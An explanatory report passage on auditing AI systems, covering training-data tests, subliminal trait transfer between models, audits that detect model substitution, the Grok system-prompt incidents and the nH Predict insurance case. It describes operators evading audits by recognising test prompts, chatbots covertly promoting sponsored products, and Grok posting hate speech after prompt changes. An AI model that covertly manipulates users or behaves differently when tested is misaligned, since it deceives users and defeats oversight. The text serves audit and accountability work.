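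An owner cannot reliably estimate the false-positive rate from articles published after the developer collected its data, because newer articles discuss newer events, and the model may assign them lower probabilities for that reason alone. Comparing the published text with alternatives that she never published is also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because it had learned the name from reviews, fan pages and encyclopedias.

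Rezaei and Liu (2022) showed in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership inference tests often flag items that closely resemble training data but were not part of it. In their example, an auditor presents a test result in court, and the accused company discredits her by showing that the test also flags similar items that were not in the company's training data.

One statistical remedy is to limit the share of flagged items that were not in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to add this guarantee to existing tests. But the guarantee does not strengthen a weak signal. When Banaei and colleagues used a standard procedure that aimed to keep the share to 5%, their basic score identified no documents, even in a pool where half had been in the training data. They also warn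 that such control depends on having suitable outside items for calibration.

Banaei and colleagues could measure their false-positive rate in the OLMo experiment because the developer had published everything needed to repeat the training. Zhang and colleagues' objection still holds for closed models.

Owners of a text can get sound evidence that a model trained on it if they prepare before the developer collects the data. Zhang and colleagues recommend hiding a random string, called a canary, in the published text. Suppose the owner draws one string at random from 1,000, publishes only that one, and later ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model gives them. If the model never trained on her string, the chance that it ranks in the top k is at most k/1,000, so a test that counts a top-5 rank as evidence of training has a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%. She needs to know nothing about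 the rest of the training data. The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses it elsewhere.

A watermark works in a similar way, by making the published text favour words from a secret list. The third option needs no preparation and consists of checking whether a short prompt makes the model produce a long and unusual passage word for word. Such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. All three methods can miss texts that the model trained on, since a model may train on a text without reproducing it, and a canary that it saw only once may leave too weak a trace to reach the top of the ranking.

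### What becomes possible with the data in hand

Training data attribution is the name for methods that rank training examples by their effect on an output. The best-known ones for language models, influence functions, estimate how much the model's error on a query q would rise without an example z:

influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is again a text's gradient, and H describes the curvature of the error, which affects how far the parameters would shift. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

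Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, estimated the computing and storage that attribution would need for a leading model. Calculating gradients for all the training examples takes about as much computing as a full pass of training. Storing a compressed gradient of 16,384 numbers for each of 60 billion examples takes about a petabyte. They judged this affordable for a large company and saw companies' unwillingness to share data as the greater obstacle. A company could run the search itself and release only the names of the sources, but outsiders would then have to trust its search.

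The rankings can also be hard to interpret. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. They confirmed which abilities the models had learned from those sentences, then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or construction, and the results varied with the task and the method. In earlier work they describe, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another study, keyword search was better at finding text that stated the fact.

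The rankings may still be right despite these misses, since a model can learn from text that supports a fact only indirectly. But a reader cannot easily check a ranking by looking at its top entries. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. An investigator who receives a ranking should ask which other methods the company tried and what results they gave.

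Anyone can search a fully open corpus to check whether a text was in the training data, so statistical tests are unnecessary for that purpose. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's training data for passages of at least 40 words that matched their supposedly new documents, and had to discard 156 documents. This kind of search could still miss paraphrases and shorter quotations. It would not have been possible with only a summary of the data, which some laws require.

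Many models are described as open when only their parameters are public. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition, under which a model is fully open only if all the data and computations that led to it are public. They record its lineage as a graph in which each point is a dataset or model and each computation links its inputs to its outputs. A fine-tuned model, for example, has links from its base model and its fine-tuning data. The graph starts with well-known public datasets because tracing web text back to every author would be impractical. A model can therefore be fully open in this sense even if nobody knows who wrote its data or whether they agreed to its use.

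### Checking what a developer says

A developer that keeps its training data private can still let a verifier check a claim about the data. Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single record. During training, it saves regular checkpoints of the model and records the order of the examples. The verifier, who sees the data under a confidentiality agreement, picks some stretches of training at random, repeats them from the saved checkpoints and compares the results with the developer's.

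The strength of this proof of training data depends on how much the developer is hiding. If it has falsified 50 of 1,000 stretches of training, a verifier who repeats 60 of the 1,000 at random has about a 95% chance of hitting at least one falsified stretch, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If it has falsified only one, the chance is 6%. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing a large undeclared dataset than at exposing one customer's record. These figures also assume that the verifier recognizes every falsified stretch it repeats, which it may not do if the forged steps stay within its tolerance.

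The OLMo experiment suggests a cruder check that uses only finished models. Two official training runs on the same data in different orders gave almost the same probabilities to documents outside that data. The average difference in log-probability per token was 0.0001 (standard deviation 0.0075). Inserting documents that made up only 0.135% of the tokens raised the average log-probability per token of other scientific papers by about 0.042. If a verifier retrains a model on the declared data and the developer's version is clearly better at predicting one type of document, undeclared documents of that type are a plausible cause. Differences in hardware might also contribute, and few verifiers could afford to retrain the model. Banaei and colleagues could repeat only the 50-billion-token stage, not the 4 trillion tokens before it.

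Claims about lineage can be easier to test, because fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly. Suppose the bank says it trained its language model from scratch, but the investigator suspects the bank started from an open model, A. She measures how closely each internal unit in the bank's model matches the unit in the same position in A. She then repeats the measurement 999 times, each time randomly shuffling A's units and adjusting the connections so that A's outputs stay the same. If the two models began from independent random parameters, A's original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to match the bank's model best, so it should give the closest match in only about one in 1,000 such tests.

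The bank could disguise its model by shuffling the units, so she should also try to pair up similar units before comparing them. More seriously, the test detects only copied parameters. The bank could instead have trained a new model on A's answers, a practice called distillation, which passes on behaviour without copying parameters.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a certain animal and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered out explicit references to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student acquired the preference too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

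Their theory attributes this to a shared starting point. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started separately. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary but makes the effect much stronger. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives results for small models from the Pythia family.

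| What the teacher and student shared | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same base model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Part of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws with the same frequencies, and the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference. Students based on OLMo models acquired only 5–36% of it, so order or context must matter more for them. An auditor could count the numbers in such a dataset, but she could not tell from the counts that the numbers had anything to do with animals.

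The effect extends to models that process images. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), students trained on number data from a biased teacher chose a target animal 40.4% of the time, up from 30.5%. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher had learned to express hatred of the trait, so the students had picked up the subject but not the teacher's attitude toward it.

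These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences and often use small models, but they show that a complete, searchable dataset can omit the important fact of which model wrote it. Activation differences were more informative in the one case where researchers tried them. One of the models Minder and colleagues studied had come to favour cats after training on number lists, and their agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions.

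An investigator of the bank's language model needs to know which models generated or graded its training text and what those models had learned from. Testing the preferences of these teacher models cannot fully replace knowing this history. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of a preference from the end of a teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher became about equally biased but passed on much less of the bias.

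## Establishing which system users actually reach

The bank published the parameters of its language model, and by now the investigator may know a good deal about them. But customers type their questions into a chat window in the bank's app, where other software adds text to the question, picks a model to answer it and sometimes changes the answer. If customers reach something other than the published model, her explanation of that model can be correct and still not apply to what they use.

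### Layers that change the answer

In simplified form, a chat service turns a question x into an answer y like this:

y = filter(sample_T(f_θ(s, m, r, x)))

Here s is the system prompt, m is whatever the service has stored about the customer, and r is text the service has looked up in a collection of documents or with a tool such as web search. T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. An explanation of the weights, which make up most of a model's parameters, covers only f_θ.

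| Layer | Example at the bank | Could an explanation of the weights show it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to recommend the bank's own loans | No, only how the model reacts to a prompt the investigator supplies |
| Retrieved documents | Last year's list of fees | No |
| Tools | A web search for interest rates | Only the model's tendency to use the tool, not what the tool returns |
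| Filters | A rule that blocks answers naming competitors | No |
| Memory | A note that the customer once missed a payment | No |
| Routing between models | A cheaper model for short questions | No |
| Reduced numerical precision | Parameters rounded to save memory | Only if she explains the rounded parameters |
| Sampling settings | A lower temperature | No, only the probabilities from which the service samples |
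| Unannounced update | More fine-tuning in June | Only if she has the parameters from before and after |

Sampling settings are easy to overlook. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. The service raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature setting, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1, it answers "yes" 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, the two numbers become 0.36 and 0.16, so it answers "yes" 0.36 / 0.52 = 69% of the time. Near T = 0, it almost always answers "yes".

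In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company found three causes, all in the product around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On 26 March, LeadDev reports, it introduced a bug that made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited responses between tool calls to 25 words, and the quality of the code fell. None of these changes altered the model's weights, so an explanation of the weights would have been the same before and after each one.

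Anthropic adds that each change reached different users on a different schedule, and that it did not at first reproduce the problems in its own use and tests. An outsider who tries a few questions is unlikely to reproduce them.

### Comparing the service with a reference

A more systematic check has five steps.

1. Choose a reference. For an open model, this is the published version running on the investigator's own machine. For a closed one, it is the developer's official service. To look for changes over time, it is the same service at an earlier date.
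2. Fix the prompts and settings in advance. The prompts should resemble what users really ask.
3. Sample many answers from both, starting a new session each time with memory switched off.
4. Apply a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference if both sets of answers came from the same source.
5. Repeat the comparison at regular intervals.

The reference also needs the same system prompt as the bank's app. If the app adds a prompt and the reference has none, the test will probably find a difference even when both run the same model. The investigator should therefore get the prompt from the bank or test an interface that adds no prompt.

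The simplest case is a single question with a yes-or-no answer. If the reference answers "yes" with probability p₁ and the service with probability p₂, the number of answers she needs from each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so the test wrongly finds a difference between identical systems 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If the reference answers "yes" 50% of the time and the service 40%, then n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 answers from each.

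Smaller differences take many more answers to detect. If the bank sends only one question in ten to the model that answers "yes" 40% of the time, its service answers "yes" 49% of the time overall, and the investigator needs about 39,000 answers from each side.

Repeated testing also requires larger samples to keep false alarms rare. Someone who tests an unchanged service every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces that to about one every 20 years, but keeping the same power then requires roughly 840 answers from each side.

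### A test for whole answers

Most answers are longer than "yes" or "no", and two long answers are almost never identical, even from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, dealt with this by lining up two answers to the same prompt and counting the positions at which they match. They then compared three averages:

distance = A + B − 2C

The distance is A + B − 2C, where A is the average number of matches between two reference answers, B between two of the service's answers, and C between one of each. If both sets come from the same source, the distance should be close to zero. If A is 20, B is 22 and C is 18, the distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. To judge whether 6 is more than chance, the investigator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or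 more, she rejects the idea that the sources are the same.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect planted changes such as rounded parameters and watermarks. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit parameters from 16-bit ones.

In summer 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) run by nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. They accepted both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version as faithful, and 11 endpoints differed from both. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang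 is one of its founders.

The results depended on the prompts. Fireworks AI's version of a small Llama 3.1 model passed when asked to continue Wikipedia articles but failed on programming and general instructions. An investigator who tests only easy or unusual prompts may therefore miss changes that affect real users.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Later audits have looked for changes over time and for outright substitution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor a service for changes. The researchers sent it the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they compared averages over many requests. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks of one endpoint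 would cost about $0.14 a year.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. Although anyone can download an open model's weights, the copy a company serves can still change. When the researchers asked some of the companies what had happened, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The method works only on endpoints that reveal probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway did.

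Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers do not sell access. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them, mainly by fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two advertised as GPT-5, for example, looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

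In trials where the researchers knew which model was running, the fingerprint wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3% of the time. At that rate, they would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, so error in the method is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. But the trials covered only three kinds of substitution, and the real error rate may be higher.

A substitute can also pass an ordinary benchmark. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a cheaper model. The two models score almost the same on a set of difficult science questions, at 44.6% and 42.9%, but they score 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. The investigator should therefore include prompts on which the likely substitutes do badly.

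*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several ways a dishonest operator can make detection harder, including mixing answers from the advertised model with answers from a substitute, and recognising test prompts and treating them differently. An investigator can make test prompts harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary ones and writing new ones for each round.

### What a detected difference leaves open

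A significant result shows that the service and the reference behave differently on the chosen prompts. It does not identify which layer causes the difference, and it is not evidence of bad faith. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies also choose their own temperature, default prompts and software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who has only one reference configuration may mistake these choices for a substituted model. Auditors should run the reference in several plausible configurations and suspect a different model only if the service differs from all of them.

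*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged 78% of cases in which a different base model answered, but also 61% of cases in which the same model used a different amount of reasoning. The estimated share of substituted answers distinguished the two better, at 53% when the base model differed and 14% when only the amount of reasoning did.

The largest drop in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service but only about 37% through the resellers. The fingerprint identified the right model at all three resellers, although one was unusually far from the official version. The drop remains unexplained, and its cause could be a setting, a fault or a change that the fingerprint misses.

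A statistical difference also does not show that the answers are worse. On a programming task, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of the difference and the gap in accuracy. Finding the cause requires changing one layer at a time and repeating the test, which usually requires the operator's help.

### The Grok incidents

xAI has published some of the most detailed accounts of prompts that changed a chatbot's behaviour. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to prevent this in future and to publish Grok's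 prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

On 7 July, an update to other code brought old instructions back into use, after which Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Its engineers experimented with the instructions and blamed three lines, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok reinforce whatever users had already written, including hate speech.

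By then, xAI was publishing its prompts, but they would have misled an outside investigator. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had added a line to the public instructions over the 4 July weekend about not avoiding "politically incorrect" claims. That line seemed the obvious explanation for Grok's offensive posts, and xAI deleted it on 9 July. But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the published prompts had never included the line xAI later blamed, which was about not being afraid to offend. He urged xAI to stop publishing prompts manually and instead publish each new one automatically when it goes live.

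Elon Musk, who runs xAI, emphasized a different cause. Maginative quotes him as saying that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. Both explanations may be partly right, since the same instruction can affect different models differently. One could test this by giving the three lines to other models and giving Grok a neutral prompt. For the results of xAI's experiments, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

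Days later, xAI described a problem with Grok 4's use of web search. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison records the prompt changes xAI made in response. An explanation of the weights might have shown why the model searched, but not what the search would return that week.

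### Experiments with hidden instructions

These incidents became public because the results were so strange. Controlled experiments suggest that users seldom notice subtler instructions.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others chatted with one of five leading models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they identified that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

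| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with an instruction to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with an instruction to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

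The second and third rows make the most useful comparison because the models and the interface were the same, and the instruction to persuade raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points. An investigator with a complete explanation of all five models would not have known which participants were using a model instructed to persuade them. The labels and warning did not significantly reduce the effect, so telling users about an instruction may not protect them from it.

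Users can sometimes counteract a hidden instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated a separate set of experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens removed the instruction's effect in every model. But users have little reason to make such a request unless they suspect the advice is sponsored.

A system prompt can also have unintended effects. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models a fact about the user, such as her religion, either in the system prompt or in her message. They then asked the models to describe 50 demographic groups and measured how much the negativity of each description varied with the user's identity. In five of the models, it varied more when the fact was in the system prompt. In GPT-4o mini, it varied about equally in both cases. The researchers attribute the difference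 to the position of the information, but only the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", so the wording may account for part of the effect.

The same paper describes how the model's developer writes one prompt and the company that builds the app adds another, often without seeing the first. Even the team that runs the bank's chatbot may therefore be unable to give the investigator the full text of the prompts.

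### Why operators keep prompts and settings secret

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) sets out the usual reasons for keeping system prompts secret. A prompt may contain methods that competitors would copy. Disclosing it may also help attackers write text that overrides the operator's instructions, or help users get around safety rules. Companies that serve models have similar reasons to conceal how they cut costs.

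Users extract prompts and share them in popular online collections, which suggests that secrecy often fails, but an extracted prompt is weak evidence of the prompt a system actually uses. Willison describes a user who seemed to have obtained the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, but the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt on the web.

Some companies have also shown that publishing system prompts is commercially viable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not publish those of their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts covered its website and mobile apps but not the service it sells to developers, and they left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

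The security argument also fits some instructions better than others. Someone who read the exact rule that blocks questions about weapons might find it easier to evade, but publishing an instruction to recommend the bank's own loans would mainly help customers.

A more sceptical view is that publishing system prompts achieves less than its supporters hope. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. They warn that regulators who inspect the text may gain a "false sense of control", because models do not reliably follow their prompts. This is a good reason to test the service as well as read its prompt, but it does not justify keeping the prompt secret. Without the prompt, an investigator cannot set up the right reference for comparison or tell whether the model is following the operator's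 instructions.

Operators who will not publish their prompts or settings could still publish a log of when they changed each layer. The bank's log might list only a system prompt change on 3 June and a model change on 20 June. These entries would give nothing useful to a competitor or an attacker, but a customer who received bad advice on 10 June would know to ask about the version in use between those dates.

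## Tracing how an institution uses the output

Once the investigator knows which version of the model scored the applicant, she can trace how the bank used the score. The score of 0.40 was above the cut-off of 0.30, but the loan officer could still have granted the loan with a manager's signature. To learn why he didn't, she needs to know what the bank expects of its officers and what happens to those who disagree with the model's scores.

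### From one score to a decision

Someone tracing how an institution uses a model's output should begin with a single case and list everyone who handled it, what each person saw, and what each could have changed. One case may be unusual, so they should then collect the same information for many others.

| Stage | Records to collect | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Lending policy, with the date of each change | Decisions switch at a score that the policy does not mention |
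| Staff targets | Performance reviews, bonus rules, disciplinary files | Staff lose pay or jobs for departing from the score |
| Overrides | Each recommendation, the final decision and the reason | Almost no overrides |
| Appeals | Refusals, appeals and results, counted by person | Few appeals, most of them successful |
| Outcomes | Decisions and their effects, before and after deployment | A jump when the system or a target changes |

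A low override rate does not prove that officers agree with the model, because they may be avoiding asking managers for the signatures an override requires. Suppose the model recommended 1,000 refusals last year and officers overruled 12 of them, or 1.2%. To test whether officers agreed with the rest, the investigator can give them 200 of the refused applications, chosen at random and mixed with approved ones, without the scores. If they would grant 50 of the 200 loans, or 25%, they disagree with the model far more often than they overrule it.

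She then gives the same applications to other officers, this time with the scores, and tells them they need no signature. If they grant 46, the signature rule probably stops officers in practice. If they grant only 5, they are deferring to the score. The officers know that no money is at stake, so they may be more generous than usual in both tests.

Her results apply only to this bank. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that identical algorithms can lead to different outcomes in different organisations.

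### The nH Predict case

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. After a fall or a stroke, a member may need weeks of rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in the facility.

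Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, traced one of these estimates to a decision. The software predicted a stay of 16.6 days for a patient named Walter. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and two days later she received a payment denial. So a doctor used the prediction in at least one case. But Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, so her case is not direct evidence about UnitedHealth's own plans.

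STAT also reported that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that patients needed more time. The Online Journalism Awards' summary of the series, *Denied by AI*, adds that employees who departed from the predictions risked losing their jobs.

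UnitedHealth gives a different account. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* quotes a naviHealth spokesman as saying that the predictions "are estimates only". In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's lawyers say that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They say that only medical directors, who are doctors, can deny care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

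Even if UnitedHealth is right about who denies care, the software could still affect the timing of denials. The lawyers also say that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a case, at which point they either extend the stay or refer the case to a medical director. If a prediction moves that review from day 25 to day 15, the patient could lose her coverage ten days earlier, even if the doctor who denies it never looks at the prediction.

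A staff target with a 1% allowance would make the effect stronger, because 1% of a predicted 16.6-day stay is about four hours. The target may have applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, which would leave a little more room for individual differences. Twenty patients with predicted stays of 16 days would have 320 days in total and a shared allowance of 3.2 days. If one patient needed an extra week, others would have to leave early for the coordinator to meet the target.

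Such a target also makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose half the patients need 12 days and half need 24, and the model predicts 18 for everyone. Its average error is 6 days. If the insurer stops paying on day 18 and the remaining patients leave, the recorded stays are 12 and 18 days, and the average error falls to 3. A model retrained on those stays would predict 15, and cutting stays at 15 days would reduce the error to 1.5. The investigator should therefore test the predictions against stays that the insurer did not shorten, or against an independent assessment of need.

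Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) is a set of allegations. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on data and internal documents from three insurers. Public accounts of the case often mix the complaint's allegations with the report's findings.

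| Statement | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022 | Senate staff | A finding from the company's own data |
| nH Predict caused more denials | Plaintiffs | An allegation; Senate staff leave the cause open |
| Managers wanted stays within 1% of predictions | STAT, and the plaintiffs citing STAT | Reported, but no court has ruled on it |
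| Medical directors deny care without relying on nH Predict | UnitedHealth | Stated in declarations to the court; the plaintiffs dispute it |
| Appeals reverse over 90% of denials | Plaintiffs | An allegation made "upon information and belief" |

### Comparing denials before and after

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay, more than doubled, while its rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. For skilled nursing facilities, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Insurers make the overall rate public, and anyone who saw only that figure would have missed these increases.

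Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* argues that outcome figures like these can show outsiders when to investigate further without exposing anything confidential. That seems right, and an increase this large deserved an investigation whatever its cause. But several facts make it hard to attribute the increase to nH Predict.

The Senate figures cover requests for approval before care begins, but the reported staff targets concern how long patients stay afterwards. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement, which would connect the software to admissions. The company told Senate staff that the wording was an error if it implied that nH Predict determined admissions. Its lawyers later wrote that coordinators had not used the software for any part of these reviews since May 2023, which suggests that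 they had used it for some part before then.

The timing is also unclear. UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, which would mean the 2019 baseline already includes six months with the software. But Senate staff call 2022 the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The 3% target reportedly dates from 2022 and the 1% target from 2023. The Senate figures end before 2023, so the 1% target cannot have caused the increase.

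In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare also tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent others to human reviewers. According to committee minutes, the tests led to faster reviews and more denials. The company attributed the increase in denials to reviewers finding evidence they had previously missed.

An investigator can rule out some explanations by comparing one insurer with a similar one. At CVS, another large insurer, the denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable over the same years, so a nationwide cause such as the pandemic probably does not explain the whole increase at UnitedHealthcare. But denial rates do not reflect changes in the number of requests. Requests to CVS for post-acute care grew by 57.5% while its membership grew by about 40%, so even a constant denial rate would mean about 12% more denials per member.

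Denying more care does not necessarily harm patients, since some care may do little good. *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) describes a study in which nH Predict reduced post-acute care by 13%, mainly by shortening long stays, with no increase in deaths or hospital readmissions. This is the best evidence in the software's favour. But deaths and readmissions do not measure whether patients could walk safely when they went home, or whether their families paid for them to stay.

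### What appeals reveal

The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and Cofone writes that UnitedHealth knew both this figure and the reversal rate of about nine in ten. However, the plaintiffs took the 0.2% from a study of a different kind of insurance, plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. UnitedHealth may know its own appeal rate, but the complaint does not establish it.

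If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to at most about 200 appeals, of which about 180 would succeed. Appeals would therefore correct only 0.18% of denials. Nobody would review the other 99,800, and the appeals alone cannot show how many of them were wrong. Two very different error rates would produce the same figures:

| | If 5% of denials are wrong | If 90% of denials are wrong |
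|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 5,000 | 90,000 |
| Successful appeals against them | 180 (3.6%) | 180 (0.2%) |
| Correct denials | 95,000 | 10,000 |
| Failed appeals against them | 20 (0.02%) | 20 (0.2%) |

The plaintiffs' claim that the model has a "90% error rate" assumes that patients with weak cases appeal as often as those with strong ones. People with strong cases probably appeal more, which would make 90% too high, although the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. A reversal is also not always a judgment on the merits. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when an appeal reaches a federal administrative judge.

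The investigator should count outcomes by person, because a successful appeal may not restore a patient's care for long. According to the complaint, Glennette Kell, who could not walk after knee surgery, won an appeal on 27 September 2023, but UnitedHealth had sent her a second denial the day before. She lost two more appeals in October and paid about $10,000 for her care. A list of appeals would show her case as one success and two failures.

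Independent doctors can estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of all denials, whether or not the patients appealed. If they reviewed 400 and found 80 wrong, they would estimate an error rate of 20%, give or take about 4 percentage points. The inspector general of the US health department did something similar for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019, and found that 13% should have been approved. That figure covers several insurers and many types of care, so it is not an estimate for nH Predict. But at that rate, 100,000 denials would include 13,000 wrongful ones, and 180 successful appeals would correct only 1.4% of them.

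### The order to produce internal documents

UnitedHealth holds most of the records that could settle these disputes. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims. The judge let the claims for breach of contract continue because the company had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

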